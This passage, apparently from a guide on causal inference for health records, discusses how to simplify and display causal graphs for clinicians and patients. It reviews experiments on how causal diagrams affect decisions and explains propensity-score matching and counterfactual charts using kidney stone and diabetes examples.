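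Without the mark, the drawing shows a chain in which stone size affects success only through the choice of operation. A reader who took it that way would see no confounder and trust the raw totals. The same problem arises with any confounder that directly affects the outcome, as long as the graph also shows an effect of treatment. The confounder must then be above treatment and treatment above the outcome, so the link from confounder to outcome always skips a layer. A health version of this program should therefore always draw the links from confounders to the outcome.

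The thickness of a line shows how much the graph's score depends on that link. Unlike arrow support, this measure involves no resampling. It grows with the number of patients, so in national records even a trivial link can get a thick line.

The largest graph Xie and colleagues drew had 100 variables and 186 links. They evaluated the program with two case studies, neither of them medical. Two education analysts used it to look for causes of dropping out in the records of 3,500 students. Three marketing analysts, who had helped design the program, used it to explore 10,000 visits to an online shop. The analysts liked the top-down layout and quickly spotted faults in the shop's data. They also kept asking why a given link was there, which the program couldn't explain.

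The education study shows how easily a clear drawing can make a weak conclusion seem stronger. When the analysts set every student's course to a special competitive class, the predicted dropout rate rose from 1.3% to 7%, and they suggested that competitive pressure was the cause. But the class selects students by their entrance marks, which the data did not include, so the program couldn't separate the effect of the class from the effect of which students it admits. Xie and colleagues didn't measure whether people read the graph correctly, and they left controlled experiments for later.

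### Hiding doubtful arrows and distant variables

A builder can also hide every arrow whose support is below a cut-off, much as the Japanese researchers kept only the arrows that recurred each year. Readers may then take a missing arrow as a finding of no effect. Arrows that an expert added by hand have no support value, so a filter that makes no exception for them removes them too.

The cut-off should apply to the link rather than to its direction. In the earlier example of BMI and blood pressure, a 60% cut-off on arrows would delete a link with 99% support. Drawing the link without an arrowhead is more accurate. In very large datasets a cut-off removes few links, because even weak associations reappear in nearly every resample.

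Another approach is to show one variable and its immediate surroundings. The standard choice is the Markov blanket, which consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these values are known, nothing else in the graph helps to predict the variable. In the earlier example, the Markov blanket of heart failure contains breathlessness, which is an effect of heart failure, and chest infection, which is another cause of breathlessness.

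A Markov blanket, like the small sets of variables in the spinal cord study, isn't a list of confounders. It also leaves out variables further away in the graph, such as the reason a direct cause differs between patients. The outcome's blanket will often omit the treatment's side effects, which matter when deciding on a treatment.

### Merging variables into groups

Merging keeps every variable but draws several of them as one. Zeng, Markakis and colleagues (2025), in *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)*, worked out how to do this without making the graph useless for causal questions. (DAG, for directed acyclic graph, is the technical name for a graph of arrows without loops.) Their algorithm, CaGreS, starts with the full graph and a limit on the number of groups:

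1. Rule out any pair that would create a loop. This happens when a path runs from one to the other through a third variable. Stone size and success can't merge, for example, because treatment lies between them.
2. For each remaining pair, count the arrows that merging would add. Anyone who sees only the group has to allow for an arrow between any two members, from every cause of the group to every member, and from every member to every effect of the group. The cost of merging is the number of these arrows that the original graph lacks.
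3. Merge the cheapest pair, choosing at random if there is a tie, and repeat until the graph is within the limit.

The user can also forbid merging variables with unrelated meanings. Finding the best possible grouping is NP-hard, so CaGreS settles for a good one.

The main example from Zeng and colleagues is a graph of 12 measurements from a cloud database, joined by 23 arrows. To check the whole graph, an expert would have to consider 66 pairs of measurements. CaGreS reduced the graph to five groups. A general-purpose program for shrinking graphs also produced five groups, but the arrows between them formed loops, which made the result unusable for calculating effects.

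Several kinds of conclusion survive the merging, provided the full graph was right:

- **Direction between groups.** If one variable affects another in a different group, the merged graph has a path in the same direction.
- **Independence.** If the merged graph implies that two groups are unrelated once others are held fixed, that is also true in the full graph.
- **Effects.** If an analyst can work out the effect of one group on another from the merged graph, the method is valid for every full graph that could lie behind it. She may adjust for more variables than she needs to.

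Grouping variables hides some of the independences in the full graph, and the reader can't see which members of a group affect one another. This is serious if the treatment is in a group. In the kidney stone graph, every pair of variables already has an arrow, so merging stone size with treatment adds none, and CaGreS would not penalize the merge. The merged graph would have a single arrow, from "stone size and treatment" to success. It could stand for the true graph, in which stone size affects treatment, or for one in which treatment affects the other variable, as in the infection story.

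Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate an effect in such a case. One puts the treatment first in its group, so the estimate here would not adjust for stone size and open surgery would appear 4.6 points worse. The other calculates the effect with every possible choice of adjustment within the group, which gives a range from 4.6 points worse to 5.4 points better. That range reflects the uncertainty accurately but doesn't help a urologist choose a treatment. Graph builders should always keep the treatment and the outcome out of groups.

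Merging can also hide mistakes without causing harm. When Zeng and colleagues deleted one true arrow from the database graph, CaGreS produced the same five groups. When they added five false arrows, the merged graph had nine arrows to check instead of 28, and a hypothetical reader who questioned two of those nine would have found three of the false ones. They tested the algorithm on six datasets, none of them from health records, and estimates from its merged graphs were closer to those from the full graphs than estimates from other practical methods were. They did not test whether people understand a merged graph better.

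### One drawing for each disease

Many patients have several diseases at once, and a single graph of all those diseases soon becomes crowded. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Analysis of Multi-outcome Causal Graphs*, worked with medical experts on a system that draws a separate graph for each disease and shows the graphs side by side.

The user first builds each graph. Three algorithms run on the same data, and the screen overlays their links in black, blue and orange. The user starts from the black graph, produced by the PC algorithm, and adds, deletes or reverses arrows.

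Fan and colleagues tried the three algorithms on two small textbook networks with known answers. Together, the algorithms found all of the true links in one network and 92% in the other, ignoring direction, but they also linked 67% and 54%, respectively, of the pairs that should have had no link. Every link that all three found was real. Fan and colleagues argue that an expert can delete a false link more easily than think of a missing one, which seems right for absurd links but less so for plausible ones. Agreement among the algorithms is weaker evidence in real records, because an unrecorded confounder can lead all three to the same false link.

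To make the finished graphs easier to compare, the system combines them into one large graph and uses it to position each variable. Variables that several diseases share, such as age or smoking, keep the same position in every small graph. The system removes empty space and adds small symbols to show how far each variable has moved. Solid lines show positive effects and dashed lines negative ones. Thicker lines show larger effects, whereas in Causality Explorer thickness shows confidence. A hospital that used both would need a clear key.

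Very few people took part in the evaluation. One clinician, a co-author who had helped with the design, explored data on 98,530 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and a survey of 13,860 older people in China. She compared the graphs for high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia caused by poor nutrition. Because an arrow ran directly from smoking to high blood pressure, but smoking had no clear effect on diabetes, she concluded that giving up smoking may do more to control blood pressure than diabetes.

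Some arrows surprised her. Age and smoking both seemed to lower the risk of high blood pressure, and she suggested that "fewer heavy smokers can live old enough". Another possible explanation is how patients were selected. Everyone in the British data had at least one of eight diseases, so anyone without high blood pressure had one of the others. Age and smoking raise the risk of many diseases, so this selection alone could make them look protective, just as heart failure seemed to protect breathless patients from chest infections. The drawing does not show that the data excluded people with none of the eight diseases.

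Fan and colleagues then had three experts, including the same clinician, try the system while thinking aloud, with two of the researchers there to answer questions. All three liked it, and they preferred the combined graph for up to three diseases and the side-by-side graphs for more. The researchers didn't test the experts on questions with known answers, and they couldn't compare the system with earlier ones because none was available to run. In the researchers' experience, the drawing becomes cluttered with more than about ten variables per disease, far fewer than the 50 to 100 points at which people in the path experiment failed.

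### A grid instead of lines, and a graph cut down in three steps

The builder can avoid crossings by replacing the lines with a grid that has a row for each cause and a column for each effect. This grid shows an invented graph for the diabetes tool, with 12 variables and 16 arrows. Each number is the support for one arrow.

| | Kidney function | Heart disease | Drug chosen | Blood pressure | Severe low blood sugar | Heart attack or stroke | Falls |
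|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 99% | | | | | |
| Smoking | | 97% | | | | | |
| Weight | | 74% | | | | | |
| Ability to pay | | | by hand | | | by hand | |
| Alcohol | | | | | 22% | | |
| Kidney function | | | 100% | | | 81% | |
| Heart disease | | | 95% | | | 100% | |
| Drug chosen | | | | 92% | 98% | 68% | |
| Blood pressure | | | | | | 96% | |
| Severe low blood sugar | | | | | | | 63% |

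Direct confounders are easy to find in the grid because their rows have entries under both "drug chosen" and "heart attack or stroke". Here they are ability to pay, kidney function and heart disease. Paths are harder to follow. To see that the drug can lead to falls, the reader has to find severe low blood sugar in the drug's row, then find falls in the row for severe low blood sugar. Yoghourdjian and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, with up to 100 points and 3,600 links, grids worked better than lines for many tasks but not for following paths, which was very difficult in a grid at any density.

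Now suppose the builder wants a drawing small enough for a doctor's screen and reduces the graph in three steps.

| Step | Variables | Arrows | A question the reader can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 12 | 16 | |
| 1. Hide arrows without at least 50% support | 10 | 13 | Do patients on the newer drug do better partly because they are richer? |
| 2. Show only heart attack or stroke and its Markov blanket | 5 | 7 | Can the drug cause severe low blood sugar, and so falls? |
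| 3. Merge kidney function with heart disease | 4 | 5 | Do doctors consider kidney function, heart disease or both when they choose a drug? |

The result is easy to read:

```
  kidney function and
     heart disease -------------.
          |                     |
          v                     v
     drug chosen --------> heart attack
          |                 or stroke
          v                     ^
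    blood pressure -------------'
```

Step 3 does the least harm because it adds only one possible arrow, between kidney function and heart disease, and an analyst would adjust for both anyway. Step 2 hides low blood sugar, a side effect that patients would want to know about, so the screen needs a second drawing to show it. Step 2 also leaves blood pressure in view, and someone who mistook it for a confounder and adjusted for it would remove part of the drug's benefit from the estimate.

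Step 1 is the worst because it deletes ability to pay, a confounder that the regional drug committee had added by hand. It was also hardly necessary, since steps 2 and 3 alone would give a drawing with five variables and seven arrows. That drawing would still include ability to pay, because it directly affects the outcome.

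## Fitting the diagram to the decision and to what the reader already knows

Even a simple causal diagram, with four variables and no crossing lines, can lead people to a worse decision than they would have made without it. They have to work out which arrows matter for their choice and combine the diagram with what they already believe. Most of the experiments on how well people do this come from the computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg, the psychologist Jessecae Marsh and their colleagues. These experiments measure decision accuracy, the share of people who choose the option that the evidence favours, which in practice is the option the researchers marked as correct.

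### A diagram that made an easy question harder

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (*How causal information affects decisions*, 2020) asked 1,718 US adults to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could walk for 30 minutes every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid going out with friends or watch less television. The researchers marked the diet as correct because it affects weight most directly. One group saw only the question. A second also read a short text about what affects body weight, and a third saw the same information as a causal diagram, with a plus or minus sign on each arrow.

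Without extra information, 88.8% chose the diet. With the text, 82.7% did, and with the diagram, 80.1%. The gap between text and diagram could be due to chance, but the drop from 88.8% is very unlikely to be. The most common mistake was choosing the weekend walk, which 9.1% did without information and 14.5% did with either kind. Perhaps the information reminded people that exercise affects weight, and they didn't consider how much one walk a week would do.

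People who called the diagram helpful were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the 52 people who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that a builder learns little by asking users whether a diagram helped.

The next question was about type 2 diabetes, which fewer people know well. In it, Bob has just been diagnosed, wants to avoid insulin injections, and is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The answer scored as correct was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, because this acts on two causes of high blood sugar. Zheng and colleagues later asked new people both questions and added one about Alan, who wants to avoid diabetes.

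| Question and readers | No information | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight, general public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| The same, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's dinner, people without type 2 diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| The same, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |
| Alan's risk, people without diabetes | 68.9% | 74.7% |
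| Alan's risk, people with type 2 diabetes | 100% (7 of 7) | 33.3% (2 of 6) |

Bob's diagram clearly worked for people without the disease, and the repeat confirmed it. The results for patients are much weaker. With ten people in a group, one different answer changes the score by ten points, so the fall from 61.5% to 50% could easily be due to chance. The drop on Alan's question is larger, but Zheng and colleagues call that comparison exploratory.

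Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. On Jane's question, where the diagram misled people, the share who were very confident fell from 82.6% without information to 69.5% with the diagram. That drop is better than people staying just as confident in wrong answers. On Bob's question, the share of people without diabetes who were very confident rose from 41.7% to 68.8%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could read the diagrams, using made-up questions about factory switches, robots and aliens, on which nobody had prior beliefs. People who saw a diagram got 81% right. The best format depended on the shape of the graph. On a question where coloured lights affected two robots in different ways, 81.1% were right with a diagram and 69.4% with text. On a question about a simple chain, where one alien passes a thought to a second, who passes it to a third, 78.6% were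 right with text and 70.2% with a diagram.

They concluded that the difficulty comes from combining a diagram with what people already know. Results from a question about retirement savings seemed to support this: accuracy fell from 70.3% to 58.0% when people saw causal text or a diagram, whether or not they had managed a retirement plan.

Experience can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Tell me something I don’t know*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked people without diabetes five questions about preventing and managing it. They scored 74.8% without a diagram and 60.1% with one. In a second experiment, the scores were 72.1% and 58.6%. Bob's diagram had helped the same kind of people. Among the roughly 100 patients in the first experiment, a diagram made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt the big drops in the much smaller patient groups above.

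The studies differ in how many questions each diagram had to cover. Zheng and colleagues drew Bob's diagram for a single question and kept it simple. Kleinberg and Marsh used two diagrams for five questions, so readers had to find the relevant part.

### Cutting the diagram down to one decision

Two members of the same team tested this idea in six experiments with about 2,300 people, published in 2023. They began with a simplified version of the Foresight obesity map. For each question, one group saw the whole diagram, another saw a tailored diagram with only the path that led to the marked answer, and a third saw no diagram.

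They then wrote questions on 12 other topics, such as saving money, buying a house and raising funds for a cat's dental surgery, each with a full diagram of 12 variables. In two of the experiments, they coloured the relevant path orange instead of removing the rest of the diagram.

| Questions | No diagram | Full diagram | Relevant path only | Relevant path highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% | |
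| Body weight, new group | 65.4% | 61.5% | | 75.7% |
| 12 topics | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | |
| 12 topics, new group | 65.8% | 65.1% | | 81.1% |
| 12 topics, another new group | 54.0% | 58.6% | 74.6% | |

The full diagram was never significantly better than no diagram, and the tailored diagram was always better than both. Highlighting also beat the full diagram each time, though for body weight its lead over no diagram could have been due to chance. The scores without a diagram vary by up to 12 points on the same 12 questions, so comparisons between rows are risky. For example, the table can't show whether highlighting works better than cutting, because no experiment tested both on the same group of recruits.

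Orange highlighting helped people even though the highlighted diagram contained just as much information as the full one. This suggests that the full diagrams failed mostly because people didn't know where to look, rather than because they had trouble reconciling all that information with their beliefs.

In the last experiment in the table, another group saw the tailored diagram plus just two more variables and their arrows, taken from the full diagram. This group's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 74.6% for the tailored diagram alone, and was not significantly different from accuracy with the full diagram or no diagram. The additions should have made the questions easier, because the researchers had chosen arrows that counted against one of the wrong answers. In the fundraising question, the extra path showed that public recognition encourages donations, and one of the wrong answers was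 to keep all donations anonymous.

Size alone seems to matter less. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, showed 598 people diagrams of 2 to 11 variables, each containing the path to the answer marked as correct. Accuracy was 76% with two or five variables, 73% with seven and 70% with eleven. This is hard to reconcile with the previous result, where two extra variables lowered accuracy by 11 points. What the extra arrows lead to may matter more than how many there are, since some of Korshakova's additions only filled in detail on the same chain. Korshakova's study had no group without a diagram, so it doesn't show whether a diagram of any size helped.

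In a second experiment, Korshakova and colleagues found that diagrams with a small loop did better than diagrams of the same size without one, at 74% against 69%. In one such loop, for example, staying focused helps people manage their time, and managing their time helps them stay focused. Causal graphs can't contain loops, so software that learns causal graphs from health records could not offer this advantage.

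#### What people picked for themselves

In the last of the 2023 experiments, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question.

| What they asked for | Share of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 21% | 64.6% |
| Just the basics (tailored diagram) | 42% | 80.2% |
| The basics plus a little extra | 23% | 77.0% |
| All the information (full diagram) | 14% | 69.7% |

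The most popular choice was also the best one, but more than half the time people chose something else. Scores were only three points lower with the two extra variables, a difference that could be due to chance. Because people chose their own groups, the table combines the effect of the diagram with differences in who asks for it. People who wanted no information were the most confident on average, and across all 800 people, the more confident were slightly less accurate.

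People with some graduate education did worse than others when they used the two simpler diagrams, but not when they chose the full diagram or none. The researchers suggest that highly educated people may distrust a simple drawing and fill in what they think is missing. This should concern anyone who designs diagrams for doctors, although nobody has tested whether clinicians do the same with medical diagrams.

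### When the reader half agrees

The 2023 experiments don't rule out a role for beliefs, which *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely. In that study, 337 people answered four questions, about weight, retirement savings, preventing diabetes and treating low blood sugar. For each question, each person was randomly assigned to see no information, a text or a diagram. Accuracy was 61.6% with no information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. The difference between text and diagram could be due to chance.

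The participants also wrote down how they had decided. Without information, people who mentioned their own experience, their prior knowledge or how practical an option was tended to be right more often. With a diagram, none of these was linked to better answers. So a diagram may stop people from using reasoning that would have helped them. Many people also considered things that no diagram covered. One called a healthy diet the hardest option because it takes effort every day, while another called it one of the easier ones.

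People who had seen a text or a diagram then described how it compared with their own beliefs. Among those who saw text, people who partly agreed with it were less likely to have chosen the right answer, while those who disagreed entirely were more likely to. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that people who partly agree have to merge two accounts while making the decision, which is hard, whereas those who fully agree have nothing to reconcile and those who fully disagree can ignore the text and rely on what they know.

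Fitting an explanation to what the reader already knows is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is thin, and for diagrams there is none. Among people who saw a diagram, partial agreement between their beliefs and the diagram had no significant link with accuracy. Only relying entirely on the diagram did, and people usually did that because they had no strong views on the subject. The researchers drew their categories from the same answers they then analysed, and they didn't check whether anyone's beliefs were true. People described their beliefs after answering, so struggling with a question may have affected what they wrote.

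In *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025) studied decisions about managing type 2 diabetes. People who knew more about the disease made better decisions, but those who thought they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams helped regardless of what people knew beforehand.

Earlier results were less clear. Kleinberg and Marsh found no link between people's scores on a 24-question diabetes quiz and their decisions. Zheng and colleagues found that knowledge helped with the savings question but not the diabetes one, and that people who rated their knowledge of diabetes highly did slightly worse on a quiz about it. Asking people how much they know about diabetes and choosing a diagram to match would therefore often lead to a poor choice. The finding that simpler diagrams helped everyone is more useful, because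 builders can make one simple version instead of several.

Another approach is to make readers notice the gaps in their knowledge first. Kleinberg and Marsh asked some people without diabetes to explain, step by step, how the disease develops and how treatment controls it. These people then rated their own understanding lower, and with a diagram they scored 70.6%, compared with 60.1% for people who had only listed facts about diabetes. Taking the quiz first had a similar effect, raising accuracy with a diagram from 58.6% to 71.8%. In both cases, however, people who saw no diagram did just as well, so the diagram no longer did harm but still didn't help. Explaining first made no significant difference for people who had diabetes.

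### Who chooses the path

The benefit of tailored diagrams is the strongest result here, since it held across several experiments and 13 topics. But it applies to diagrams drawn by researchers who knew which answer was marked correct and showed the path to it. Readers could get the question right by following the drawing, so the 84% on the weight questions shows how many people followed the diagram, not whether they understood the causes of weight gain any better.

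Someone therefore has to choose the path before the diagram can help, and a bad choice will presumably lead readers to the wrong answer. In the first experiment, a tailored diagram raised accuracy by 16 points. Suppose a diagram that favours the wrong option lowers accuracy by the same amount. If one diagram in ten did so, the average gain would still be 12.8 points, which would hide the harm to readers who would have done better with no diagram. None of the experiments included a tailored diagram with a wrong path.

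In one question, the causal path shown in the diagram strongly affected people's choices. Daniel wants to lose weight, and spends his weekends watching television and cooking with his brother and sister. He could add vegetables to his recipes or fast-forward through the commercials. The tailored diagram showed that food advertisements affect diet, which affects weight. Without a diagram, the vast majority chose the vegetables. When shown this diagram, far fewer did, and many more chose to skip the commercials, which acts on the first cause in the chain.

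Acting on the first cause in a chain is usually the weaker option, because each step can fail. As an invented example, suppose a better diet would work for 40 in 100 people like Daniel, and skipping commercials would improve the diet of 30 in 100. Skipping commercials would then work for about 12 in 100. The researchers don't count either answer as wrong, because in real life a root cause may affect weight by several routes. But a diagram that starts with "food advertisements" makes them look like the place to act, when they come first only because the person who drew it didn't trace the causes further back.

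Tailoring also removes information a reader needs to check the model. Tailoring the kidney stone graph to a patient's question, "Which operation is more likely to clear my stones?", would leave only the arrow from treatment to success. That might be enough for the patient, provided the 5.4-point lead for open surgery is right. A urologist checking that figure would need the two arrows from stone size, which the tailored diagram leaves out. In all of these experiments, people chose between actions and did not have to find mistakes in a diagram.

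People may also trust a diagram less if it lacks something they expect. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh showed 150 people diagrams on eight subjects, such as why hair goes grey. Some diagrams were complete, some lacked the cause that people in a pilot study had mentioned most often (ageing, in the case of grey hair), and some lacked the cause they had mentioned least often. On a scale from 0 to 6, average trust was 4.27 for the complete diagrams, 3.95 for those without the most mentioned cause, and 4.50 for those without the least mentioned one. When a well-known cause was missing, 29% of the explanations people chose were that the diagram's maker didn't know about it.

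These differences are small, and the ratings don't show whether people would refuse to use the diagram. Still, they make it hard to choose which variables to include, because adding two true but irrelevant variables can cancel the benefit of tailoring, and leaving out an expected one can make people doubt the rest. A partial solution is to shorten paths. In a second experiment, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh found that leaving out one step of a path didn't harm people's opinion of the diagram. Many people assumed that the other steps implied the missing one.

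The test conditions also differed from those in a clinic. The participants were US adults on paid survey sites who advised imaginary people, so the decisions did not affect their own lives. The researchers drew the diagrams by hand from published guidance and made sure that one option was best. A real choice between two drugs often has no single best option, because one drug may prevent more strokes while the other costs less.

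Nobody in this line of work has shown patients or doctors a graph that an algorithm learned from health records and counted how many questions they answered correctly. Korshakova and colleagues reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery from five leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2022, and found none that tested whether people could use the output for a task.

### Graphs for one patient

Some researchers want software to do the tailoring by learning a separate graph for each patient. One proposal, *PerCaM-Health* (Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026), first learns a single graph from all patients' records, because one patient's records are usually too short and patchy to learn a graph from. It then strengthens or weakens each arrow to fit the patient's own data, drops arrows that become too weak, and repeats the adjustment over successive stretches of time. It never adds an arrow that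 the general graph lacks.

Khatibi and colleagues tested the method on 120 simulated patients, with six variables: steps walked, sleep, taking medication as prescribed, stress, inflammation and blood sugar. It found 97% of the real arrows, and 92% of the arrows it drew were real, better than the nine other approaches tested. The simulation suited the method because the researchers generated each patient by varying one shared graph, as the method assumes. They leave tests in real healthcare settings to future work and report no test of whether patients or doctors can use the graphs.

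A graph that fits the patient may still not fit the decision. In the simulation, five of the seven true arrows point to blood sugar, so a patient who wanted to know whether walking more would help would still have to find the relevant arrow among the five, as people had to with the full diagrams above. The software also doesn't account for what the patient already believes. If the 2023 results hold for these graphs, a builder would need to cut each one down again for each decision.

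### A leaflet and a clinic screen

The diabetes tool might show a diagram in a patient leaflet or on a doctor's screen, and the two need different drawings. The patient mainly has to choose, while the doctor also has to judge whether the model should influence the choice. The steps below are based on the experiments where there is evidence, and on judgement elsewhere.

For the leaflet:

1. Write the decision as a question with its real options. Here it might be "Which drug should I add to metformin, an SGLT2 inhibitor or a sulfonylurea?" A leaflet about "living with diabetes" serves a dozen decisions, and a diagram for all of them will probably help with none.
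2. Before anyone sees which drug the model favours, ask a few patients and a doctor to list the outcomes that could change the choice. Keep the path from the drug to each of these outcomes, including those that favour the other drug. The experiments kept only the path to the right answer, but a leaflet that did so would have made the decision for the patient.
3. Shorten the paths. The drug affects strokes partly through blood pressure, but a patient choosing between drugs can do without that step. Where a chain matters, put it in words, since people handled the aliens' chain better as text.
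4. Ask some other patients what they expect to see. If many of them mention diet, don't add it to the drawing. Put one sentence underneath, such as "Diet matters whichever drug you take, so it is not shown here." Nobody has tested whether such a sentence restores trust, but it costs less space than another arrow.
5. Record who chose the paths and when, in the same way as for the arrows.
6. Give one group of patients the leaflet with the diagram and another the same leaflet without it, and include people who have had diabetes for years. Drop the diagram if it doesn't lead to better decisions. Jane's question shows why this step can't be skipped, since a simple and accurate diagram made people worse at something that nine in ten already got right.

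For the diabetes tool, the first three steps might leave this:

```
                   .---> heart attack or stroke
   choice of drug -|
                   '---> severe low blood sugar,
                         which can cause falls
```

The drawing doesn't show how big each effect is, so the leaflet needs the numbers beside it. The drawing also shows only outcomes in the model's graph, so it omits genital thrush, a common side effect of SGLT2 inhibitors. Patients who have read about thrush will notice that it is missing. Thrush also matters to the choice of treatment, so the leaflet should include it even if the records are too poor for the model to estimate the effect.

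The clinic screen can open with the same drawing and add kidney function, because the benefit of the drug may differ with it and a doctor would expect to see it. Behind that, the doctor needs the full graph of 12 variables, with one set of arrows highlighted at a time. One button could highlight the paths from the drug to its outcomes. Another could highlight the variables the analysis adjusted for (kidney function, heart disease and ability to pay), with their arrows to the drug and the outcome. Highlighting is better than cutting here because it kept most or all of the benefit in the experiments and the doctor can still see whatever the builder thought irrelevant.

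The second button has the least evidence behind it. Highlighting helped lay people pick the marked answer, but that is weak evidence that it would help a doctor notice that diet is missing from the list of confounders. It could even make this harder by drawing the doctor's attention to the variables the builder did remember. To find out, a builder could delete a known confounder from the graph, show the screen to some doctors with the highlighting and to others without it, and count how many in each group notice.

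## Showing a treatment effect by comparing similar patients

The arrows in a causal diagram don't show how much difference a treatment makes, even when the diagram covers only one decision. A designer can instead show how patients who had the treatment compare with similar patients who didn't. In *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024) recommend this for datasets with too many variables for a useful causal graph, though they want such comparisons to complement graphs, not replace them. The fairness of the comparison depends on how the software decides which patients are similar.

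### Pairing patients one to one

Matching compares pairs of patients who had different treatments but are alike on the recorded confounders. For the kidney stone patients, the only recorded confounder is stone size. Among patients with small stones, 87 had open surgery and 270 had the keyhole operation, which allows 87 pairs. Among those with large stones, 263 had open surgery and 80 had the keyhole operation, which allows 80 more pairs.

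If a computer picks the partners at random, the 167 pairs will on average give these results:

- Open surgery: 81 successes with small stones, plus 73.0% of 80 large ones, makes 139.4 out of 167, or 83.5%.
- Keyhole operation: 86.7% of 87 small stones, plus 55 successes with large ones, makes 130.4 out of 167, or 78.1%.

Open surgery leads by 5.4 points, the same as after adjustment. A single random draw can easily be off by two or three points, so the builder should repeat the draw many times and report the average.

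The pairs leave out 183 of the 350 patients who had open surgery, all with large stones. The display has to show this. Open surgery's success rate is 6.4 points higher for small stones but only 4.3 points higher for large ones, so a urologist who sees mostly large stones would get a figure that is too high for her patients. A line under the chart is enough: "This comparison uses 167 of the 350 patients who had open surgery. It leaves out 183 patients with large stones, because too few similar patients had the keyhole operation." The pairs also leave out 183 keyhole patients, all with small stones.

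A builder can keep all 350 open-surgery patients by using the same keyhole patient as a match more than once. The 80 keyhole patients with large stones would then be matched to 263 open-surgery patients, about three times each. Open surgery succeeds in 78.0% of cases, 4.8 points more than the 73.2% among the matched keyhole patients. This difference estimates the effect on the kind of patient who got open surgery, and it depends heavily on how those 80 patients happened to fare.

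### The propensity score

Exact pairs are easy to find when the only confounder has two values. Twenty yes-or-no confounders make over a million combinations, so most patients would have no exact match. The usual solution is to match on the propensity score, the chance that a patient with given recorded features would get the treatment. In the kidney stone data, 87 of the 357 patients with small stones had open surgery, and 263 of the 343 with large stones did, so their scores are 0.24 and 0.77. Matching on the score here is the same as matching on stone size.

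With more confounders, the score squeezes all of them into one number. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.30, and 30 of them got the drug. If the score is right, nothing in the recorded confounders would help anyone guess which 30. Age, kidney function and the other confounders should therefore be about equally common among the 30 and the 70, and can't explain a difference in their outcomes except by chance. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved this in 1983. In practice, the analyst works through four steps:

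1. Fit a model that predicts which treatment each patient got, using only confounders that staff recorded before the treatment began.
2. Pair each treated patient with an untreated one whose score is nearly the same, and drop anyone who has no partner.
3. Check that the two groups now have similar ages, test results and so on. If they don't, change the model and match again.
4. Compare the outcomes.

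The model in step 1 should not be judged by how accurately it predicts treatment, though a vendor may advertise this. A model that predicted perfectly would give every patient a score of 0 or 1, and no patient would have a partner with a similar score. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025), a guide to estimating treatment effects from electronic health records, calls the need for comparable patients on both treatments "overlap". Of the assumptions it lists, overlap is the only one that the data can test, so a buyer should ask to see the scores of both groups on one chart.

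Patients matched on their chance of treatment may also differ greatly from each other. A 45-year-old with heart disease and an 80-year-old without it could both have a 0.30 chance of getting a drug. The groups are similar on average even though the pairs aren't, so letting doctors browse individual pairs would make a sound analysis look careless. It would be better to show each group's average for each confounder, before and after matching.

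### A chart with three groups

Researchers in data visualization have developed a related display, the counterfactual chart. It sets a group of patients beside similar patients who differ in the one thing of interest. The usual version has three groups:

- **Chosen:** the patients the user picks, such as everyone who had open surgery.
- **Similar:** patients outside the chosen group who most resemble it on the other variables.
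- **Remainder:** everyone else.

*Beyond Correlation* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024) describes the five patterns such a chart can show. Its example is whether coffee affects students' grades, but the patterns apply equally to a treatment.

| Outcomes in the three groups | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|
| All alike | The treatment makes no visible difference |
| Chosen and similar alike, remainder different | Something other than the treatment explains the difference |
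| Similar and remainder alike, chosen different | The treatment matters |
| All different | The treatment matters, and so does something else |
| Chosen and remainder alike, similar different | The treatment matters, and another factor probably has a similar effect in the remainder |

Simply comparing treated and untreated patients is misleading in the second case, because it mixes the similar patients with the rest and shows a difference that the treatment didn't cause.

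These readings depend on the similar group actually being similar, and the published rules for picking it don't guarantee that. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024), the software adds up the distances from each patient outside the chosen group to everyone in it, then picks the patients with the smallest totals, as many as there are in the chosen group. CoFact, an earlier program described in *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021), picks the nearest half of the patients outside the group. *Beyond Correlation* does the same when the chosen group is more than a third of the data.

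This is what happens when the chosen group is the 350 open-surgery patients and stone size is the measure of similarity:

| Way of picking similar patients | Who they are | Success, open surgery | Success, similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the chosen group | All 350 keyhole patients | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Nearest half of the others | 80 with large stones, 95 with small | 78.0% | 78.5% |
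| A partner for each patient, with reuse | 263 with large stones, 87 with small, counting repeats | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Because 350 patients had each operation, picking as many similar patients as chosen ones selects everyone. No patients are left for the remainder, and the chart shows the misleading raw totals under the label "similar patients".

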